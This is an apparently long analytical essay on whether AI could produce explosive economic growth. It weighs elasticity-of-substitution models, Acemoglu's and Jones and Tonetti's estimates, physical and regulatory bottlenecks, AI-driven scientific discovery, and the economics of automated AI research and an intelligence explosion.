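At the start, cooking (X₁), serving (X₂) and output (Y) all equal 1. AI then makes cooking free and unlimited, so the cooking term disappears and output only doubles, to 1/½ = 2. If the cooks become waiters, the restaurant can serve twice as much, and output rises to four times its starting level.

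| Elasticity | Output if the cooks leave | Output if the cooks become waiters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The result depends far more on the elasticity than on where the cooks go, but retraining them still doubles output in every row that has a limit.

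### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why work whose productivity rises slowly tends to take up more and more of an economy. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other people's, or they would change jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying such services, these take a growing share of spending, and the economy's growth falls towards theirs.

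Meanwhile, the fast-improving industries shrink as a share of the economy. Farming's share of American employment fell from 43% in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015, according to the White House chapter. Business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at only about 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, even though computing is everywhere. Households spend many times more on housing or health care than on computers.

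The same thing would happen in the restaurant if cooking improved by 30% a year and serving by 1%, with σ at ½ and nobody changing jobs. Output would grow by 14% in the first year, 2.7% in the eleventh and 1.1% in the twenty-first. Cooking would still be improving by 30% a year, but by then it would account for less than 1% of costs.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the task formula to American history. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from giving machines more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

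Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT to research lists of tasks, a method they call "heroic". Their results depend heavily on these figures. If automation spread only half as fast as the figures indicate, the machines' minimum lead in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

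They also calculate what would happen if AI made some existing work free and unlimited:

output afterwards / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of income that this work now earns. Software earns about 2%, so with an elasticity of 0.3, free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work, the kind people do at a computer, earns perhaps a third, and making all of it free would raise output by about 19%.

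That calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle and everyone else's work is unchanged. If the displaced workers took manual jobs, doubling the manual workforce, and were as good at the work as existing workers, output would rise by about 48%. If investment also doubled the amount of capital, output would be about 2.4 times its original level. Spread over 20 years, that would add more than four percentage points to annual growth.

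Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, which is already too high.

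If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. But in the slower simulation, growth looks the same as it would under full automation for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show whether an explosion was coming.

### Can past data measure the bottleneck?

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital, which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits, because firms in the studies could also reassign tasks from people to machines. A later draft uses 0.2, according to a critical blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

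Small differences in this elasticity matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones, in which replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by 19%. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2, but 0.3 would give 35%. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) uses a value equivalent to about 0.61 and finds that partial automation can be enough for very fast growth. With that value, making a third of the economy free would raise output by 87% even if nobody changed jobs.

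Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This suggests that the elasticity is below 1, but not how far below. If computing grew 100-fold relative to output over that period, then with an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have fallen to about 0.0001%. The actual fall was much smaller, so either computers took on new tasks almost fast enough to offset falling prices, as Jones and Tonetti's theory implies, or the elasticity is about 0.93. At 0.93, free cognitive work would raise output more than a hundredfold.

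The elasticity may also be higher in the long run, because people have a reason to find ways round a bottleneck. Baumol's quartet still needs four players, for example, but a recording lets millions hear them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, when firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The criticism is fair, though Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

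Bayesian Investor's stronger reply is that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do any of the scarce tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation causes explosive growth even with an elasticity of 0.3. The timing then depends on when machines can do the last essential jobs, and estimates of past elasticities don't show when that will happen. Bayesian Investor expects it around 2030, with growth of at least 30% by 2040, while growth in the later draft's fastest scenario reaches 13%.

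A permanent bottleneck would limit the level of output, but growth could still be explosive before output reached that limit. Suppose workers, who now earn about 60% of income, end up doing only the tasks that earn 5% today. Suppose also, as an extreme assumption, that machines do unlimited amounts of everything else. Each remaining task would have 12 times as many workers, and with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would rise about 43-fold. Growth would average about 30% a year if this took 14 years, or 10% if it took 40.

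### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. His paper that year, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers:

20% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

| Part | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | Ratings of what language models could do in 2023 |
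| Share of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | Early experiments with AI writing and customer-service tools |
| Labour's share of total costs | 57% | Industry accounts |

The first two numbers are out of date. AI systems can now finish software tasks that take people many hours, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year. The 27% saving is harder to update. Imas's running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, says that agents such as Claude Code can automate a very wide range of tasks but are too new to show up in the figures.

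Better inputs alone don't turn Acemoglu's estimate into explosive growth. Doubling each of the first three numbers gives 5.7% over ten years, or less than 0.6% a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer inputs and finds that GDP would be 1.5% higher after ten years, according to the White House chapter. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu. They got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts it at roughly 0.55% over the next decade, close to a lower figure in the 2024 paper that allowed for harder tasks.

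The formula approximates the effect of small savings. It would give a gain of only 57% even if AI did all work for free, because it doesn't account for AI workers multiplying or growth leading to further growth. Acemoglu also left out new kinds of work and faster scientific research, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that these are the most important effects, so a paper that omits them can't claim to cover AI's whole effect on the economy. This is a good objection to treating 0.7% as a forecast for AGI, but a weaker one to using the method for tools that save workers some time.

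### Robots, energy and materials

AI that could do every desk job would still need machines to nurse patients or rewire old buildings. Driving shows how long physical work can take to automate. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in one city.

Bayesian Investor replies that robots can now learn many tasks with the same general methods, so the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. In Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed project, for example, robot arms learned to tie shoelaces. This takes impressive dexterity, but a robot that can do it is still far from being able to look after a confused patient all night.

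Manufacturers would also have to build the robots. A robot that worked around the clock could work as many hours as four people, so a billion robots might be enough to match all human labour. Building that many would take 11 years at the rate the world makes cars, about 90 million a year. Once a reliable design existed, manufacturing would probably delay explosive growth by years rather than generations.

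Energy shortages can hurt growth quickly, as happened in rich economies when oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. Economies can adapt, and the United States has increased its output by more than half since 2000 with little change in energy use, though partly by importing more manufactured goods. Explosive growth would leave much less time to adapt. If output grew 30% a year, it would be about 14 times as large after a decade. Even if each unit of output needed 5% less energy every year, total energy use would rise about eightfold.

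The immediate limit on growth is how fast companies can build power plants and mines, since the sunlight that reaches the ground carries thousands of times more energy than people use. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. AI could speed up the search and the engineering, but objections from people who live near the site may still delay the mine.

### Laws, firms and customers

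Governments can protect jobs long after machines could do them. New Jersey banned self-service petrol stations in 1949, and its ban outlasted every other state's. Places with strict rules may fall behind and have to relax them, as Oregon did with petrol in 2023, but many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades despite its usefulness. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 even though neighbouring France still relied on its own.

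Licensing is an especially strong constraint on growth because it can keep displaced workers, as well as AI, out of licensed work. If that work earned a fifth of income and everything else became free, output could rise at most fivefold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, and only twofold with 0.3. A single large country with looser rules could still grow explosively, provided its remaining rules did not cover essential work.

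Slow adoption has delayed the benefits of earlier technologies. Many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the White House chapter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year only briefly, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and doubts that AI will do even that well.

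Optimists reply that a firm could hire an AI worker much as it hires a person, and that new firms could organise themselves around AI from the start. This would be convincing if AI could do whole jobs, but firms still have to rearrange work around today's tools. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that a person can expect AI's abilities to explode without expecting output to do the same. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable guess.

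Demand for any one product is limited, which is why farming employs so few people now that food is cheap. But lower prices can also greatly increase demand. More efficient lamps led people to use more lighting and more electricity, and radiologists' employment is historically high despite predictions that AI would replace them. Total demand seems unlikely to run out while billions of people are poor and firms want to build more machines. Demand is more likely to slow growth because people want things AI can't provide.

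People may prefer that other people do some kinds of work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet fans still watch human players. Bayesian Investor replies that industry can expand without such work, which is true but doesn't determine how fast GDP would grow. GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product, weighted by its share of spending. If people spent 95% of their money on human services growing by 1% a year and 5% on AI products growing by 100%, GDP would grow by about 6%. Industry could therefore expand explosively while official GDP growth was high but not explosive.

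### After the last human task

Full automation would remove human labour as a bottleneck, but AI cannot make more land. Wachter and Wachter cite work in which AI-driven growth eventually reaches a limit because the physical economy and the AI economy each need the other. The formula for free work can also be used to calculate such a limit. If land and natural resources earn 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise 20-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 3.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.3. A 20-fold rise would take 11 years at 30% annual growth, so explosive growth could last a decade even with a fixed supply of land.

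Land may also be easier to replace than that calculation suggests. American farms nearly tripled their output between 1948 and 2021 while using less land, and cities can build upwards.

Companies can expand the supply of energy and compute, unlike that of land, and neither is tied to population growth as human labour is. Moving the bottleneck from people to machines would therefore allow faster growth, but would still limit it. Growth of 30% a year would require the supply of the scarcest input to double about every 2.6 years, unless each unit of output came to need less of it. During its fastest expansion, in the 2000s, China took about five years to double its electricity output.

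## Would AI speed up scientific discovery, and would that raise growth?

In the models described above, AI workers can raise the growth rate, but the rate keeps rising only if AI also does research. The best-known optimistic forecast for AI research is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used to work in biology. Amodei imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

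Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

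The AI in this forecast does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling robots or people how to run them, but it still has to wait for the results. Cells can take weeks to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials take years. Ten laboratories running month-long experiments can produce ten results a month, but each result still takes a month. Because of these delays, Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

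### What AI has proved and calculated

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards two ideas that fitted together in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers less than six weeks. Forecasters had recently expected a proof in about 2035.

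The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Grey Enlightenment (2026) notes in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took.

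More is public about the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents solved in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that staff asked some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution, and used another AI tool to gather and share the groups' best ideas. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean.

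The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, puts the cost of all 300 billion at $15 million, using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The real cost may differ, because OpenAI used an unreleased model. Its executives said only that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

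OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even if the data had not helped, OpenAI had learned from the rumour that a solution was probably within reach.

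In October AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input. OpenAI also had a refutation, with a computer-checked proof. Both results describe only how the solving time grows as puzzles grow without limit, so they don't mean that anyone can now solve large puzzles quickly.

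The evidence from physics concerns more routine work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. One example is to find the size of the disturbances that form as a fluid flows over a flat plate. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for a total of $116. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. It solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the literature.

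Solving these problems means applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Calculation comes late in research, after someone has found a question worth asking. In their experience, though they did not measure it, agents asked to suggest problems dwell on details that physicists find dull and are bad at switching to an easier question when the first is too hard.

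### Why mathematics came first

Software can quickly check a proof or a calculation, so agents can try thousands of ideas without a laboratory and keep the one that works. Reinforcement learning relies on the same checks. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do up to 880,000 hours of work, about as much as 440 people do in a year.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects these methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams says the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both could be right, because few things outside those fields have a test as fast and clear as a proof-checker. A chemist can definitely test whether a drug works, but the test takes years and costs far more than running a program.

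### In the laboratory

Results from laboratories are more modest. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a deadly lung disease and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks that protein. The company had a drug candidate after about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in patients on a placebo. But each group had only about 18 patients, too few to settle whether the drug works.

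In materials science, Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties. Its developers asked for one with a bulk modulus (a measure of resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the designs and measured 169 gigapascals. That is close for a new compound, but it is only one example, and a useful material also has to be cheap to manufacture and last for years.

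In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same explanation but had not yet published it. The system had clues from their earlier papers, and it didn't need to run experiments because the researchers had already done them.

Reliable evidence on how much AI speeds up whole laboratories is scarce. A widely discussed 2024 working paper reported that an AI tool had helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

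In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They judged that reasoning alone was enough for six, such as writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The tasks that required more than reasoning included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials.

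### How much of a medicine's delay is thinking?

The table uses a 2010 estimate by researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly of how long a typical medicine takes.

| Stage | Years | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I: is it safe in a few people? | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 2.5 | 34% |
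| Phase III: does it work in a large trial? | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Total | 13.5 | |

If AI designed the molecule instantly, the medicine would still take nine years. AI could help more by preventing failures, since only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If it chose targets well enough to double the pass rate in Phase II, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take just as long.

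Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support this, since smaller effects take more patients to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients differ from one another). A trial therefore needs 400 patients in each group to detect an effect of 0.2, but only 25 to detect an effect of 0.8. Covid vaccines worked so well, and infections were so common, that regulators authorised the first ones within a year.

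Safety is harder to establish quickly, however well the drug works. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Some harms take years to appear, as would the benefits of a drug against ageing. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will eventually replace some human testing, and thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish. Regulators would first have to trust the models, which would require trials showing that the models predict what happens in people.

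A long delay doesn't by itself limit how many medicines arrive each year. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials, ten times as many medicines would reach patients about eight years later, provided that hospitals could recruit enough volunteers and someone paid for the trials. But on the usual schedule, most of the treatments discovered in Amodei's decade would reach patients only after it ended.

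### From discoveries to growth

A discovery raises output only once people can use it. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true and worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers and books. The proof may contain new methods that are useful elsewhere, but Williams reports that it is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. According to the official estimates that Erdil and Barnett use, research paid for by private firms contributed only 0.2 percentage points of that. They add about the same amount for public research. Research and development therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, and for half of the 0.8 points from total factor productivity. Extra capital contributed about half of the growth in output per hour, and better management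 and learning on the job contributed much of the rest.

The next table shows roughly what would happen if all research, not only biology, ran ten times as fast and people still did all the other work. The last column assumes that every gain in total factor productivity comes from research.

| Growth in output per hour | If research adds 0.4 points today | If research adds 0.8 points today |
|---|---|---|
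| Today | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Research ten times as fast | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, once investment catches up | 7.0% | 12.2% |

The growth rate in any row below the first would be the fastest sustained in American history, but no row shows explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year would require research to move about 50 times as fast on the lower estimate, or 26 times as fast on the higher one.

Keeping up even a tenfold pace would be difficult, because ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher in that industry has fallen by about 7% a year (Conversable Economist, 2020), and crop yields have grown more slowly even as the number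 of agricultural researchers has risen. Across the American economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a summary quoted by Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth steady.

If research ran ten times as fast, it would presumably use up the easier ideas ten times as fast too. Research productivity would then halve every 16 months, and research effort would have to double as often to keep up that pace. AI could supply the thinking part of that effort for a while, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. The number of laboratories, trial volunteers and telescopes has never grown nearly that fast. So mathematics and software could keep accelerating for as long as chip supply does, while medicine would probably slow down again once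 it ran short of laboratories and trial volunteers.

The history of CRISPR suggests that biology may also have a backlog of unnoticed discoveries. AI could work through the backlog quickly, which would make its first few years in biology unusually productive. Bloom and colleagues' findings are a reason not to extrapolate from those years.

### Research or ordinary work?

Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all presented science as the main way AI will benefit the world. Erdil and Barnett think most of its economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so replacing workers with AI would be worth far more outside the laboratory. A company also captures only part of the value of its discoveries, because competitors and customers benefit too. That gives AI companies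 a reason to sell office assistants first.

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which fits the table above. But they doubt it would ever be used that way. A system able to do a researcher's whole job would have to run long projects, work with colleagues and handle equipment, and by then it could also do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to transform ordinary employment before it transforms science.

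A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R and D*, argues that some research could come first. A brilliant but unreliable AI system is more useful in research than in surgery, because a scientist's success depends mostly on a few very good ideas, while a surgeon has to avoid mistakes. Its main example is AI research, where regulation is light and salaries are high enough to justify expensive AI systems.

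The results of 2026 support part of the reply. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but in the same month no model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job, and mathematicians are a tiny part of the research workforce. Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about fully automating research, which hasn't happened in any field.

Ordinary automation and research also work together to speed up growth. In the accelerating growth model described earlier, automation supplies about three quarters of the growth and research the rest. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that most of the money comes from ordinary automation, even if Amodei is right that research matters most in the long run.

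Much of what Amodei hopes for would not show up in GDP anyway. One commenter on the Forum points out that a cure for cancer would probably be worth far more to humanity than its economic value. A cheap injection that replaced years of hospital treatment could reduce measured spending on health. Biology could advance by a century in a decade while economic growth stayed below 10% a year.

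## Could AI that improves AI replace ever-larger clusters?

AI research needs both ideas and computers. If AI systems could supply the ideas, a lab might make years of progress with the chips it already owns. The clusters planned for 2028 could then prove unnecessary, and their investors could lose money. But researchers test ideas by training models, so a lab with millions of automated researchers might want far more chips than it does now, and today's spending could turn out to be too low.

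AI systems that do research would also need chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 to do a human researcher's daily work. If AI systems matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That would leave no computing power for customers, but even a small fraction of that number would exceed the thousands of human researchers that frontier labs now employ.

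### The threshold for acceleration

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, use the research equation from growth theory:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, meaning how much useful work a lab gets from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, and c sets how productive that effort is. As in the growth models, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

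While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E rises in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of E gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each improvement takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. Researchers often express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether it exceeds 1.

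The table sets β at 1.01 and starts with software quality doubling in 4.5 months, about the current rate by Ho and colleagues' estimate. The first column uses Chan and colleagues' central value for λ, and the other two use values invented for comparison.

| Time taken | λ = 1.40 | λ = 1.01 | λ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
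| Third | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine (512 times better) | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.6 years |

By the end of the first column, a year's progress at today's pace takes less than five weeks. Software becomes 512 times better in the last column too, but the ninth and last doubling alone takes more than three years.

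### Is AI research above the threshold?

Chan and colleagues' figures come from an earlier study of three fields of AI research, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval extends below 1. The study measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which misses work that labs keep secret.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas λ is normally 1 or below in growth models. With λ at 1 and the same ratio to β, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17.

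Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. The equation implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides software quality into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

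Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone means the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Efficiency is the weaker of the two. Tadepalli estimates that it has improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff numbers at frontier labs have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The r for capability is 3.45, but this assumes that AI research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do. The capability figure could be too high because some research projects last for months.

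Tadepalli ran simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a lab's research productivity by at least 15%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out at about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers'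 figure is very likely too high.

The threshold is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. It is based on algorithms improving threefold a year and research inputs growing at the same rate. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate for algorithms, the threshold falls to about 9%, and with the highest published estimate, tenfold, it falls to 7%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't tell which adjustment is larger, because labs don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

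Ord argues that such measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later. A lab can measure its returns to research only for the progress it has already made, and those returns could rise or fall with further progress. Measures of ability can also mislead. If a model completed every task of the kind METR tests without error, its METR time horizon could in principle become infinite, even though the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

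Each round of improvement also takes time. In the first column of the table, the third doubling takes less than three months, but a large training run can take three months or more. Labs can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Some research steps also have to happen in sequence, however many AI researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could postpone an explosion.

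Ord thinks progress will probably settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds of self-improvement stop getting shorter, and later level off. Even at a steady rate, software could improve about 130-fold in a year if each round took a month and made it 50% better.

### More researchers, but the same number of experiments

The equation includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips they need for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If the two were equally important and the elasticity were ½, as in the restaurant example, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double research effort without more compute for experiments. With an elasticity above 1, enough research labour could replace any number of experiments.

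*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so the paper examines how strongly the labs shifted towards compute. The first method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. The second gave −0.10, not statistically different from zero, which would mean that a lab needs the two in fixed proportions.

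An invented example shows how the same facts can support both results. Compute becomes ten times cheaper while researchers' pay stays the same, and a lab responds by using 100 times more compute per researcher. The lab seems to replace people with compute very readily. But if training a leading model now also takes 100 times more compute, each researcher can still run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times more. The lab has kept paying for the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which suggests that its researchers cannot work without them.

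The first method is right if small experiments remain informative as models grow. Otherwise, experiments have to grow too, and the second method is right. Labs use small models to predict how large ones will perform, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements make little difference in small models.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, because each rests on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the second result partly follows from it.

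Anthropic's estimates suggest that compute matters a great deal. The company says its staff report being four times as productive with AI, but would need to be about 40 times as productive as without it for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers' work about five times faster would be enough. If the relationship follows a power law, doubling researchers' speed would make progress 14% faster by Anthropic's estimate and 35% faster by Redwood's.

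If experiments limit the pace of AI progress, automating research makes clusters more valuable. A lab with millions of automated researchers waiting to test their ideas would pay more for an extra chip than a lab with a few thousand human researchers does. The case for building more chips is stronger the more slowly AI can improve its own software on existing ones.

### Methods that work only at scale

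Methods that mainly help large models can also distort estimates of r. Labs have usually scaled up their training runs after discovering a method, so part of the method's measured benefit came from the extra compute. That part would be missing during a software explosion, because compute would stay roughly fixed.

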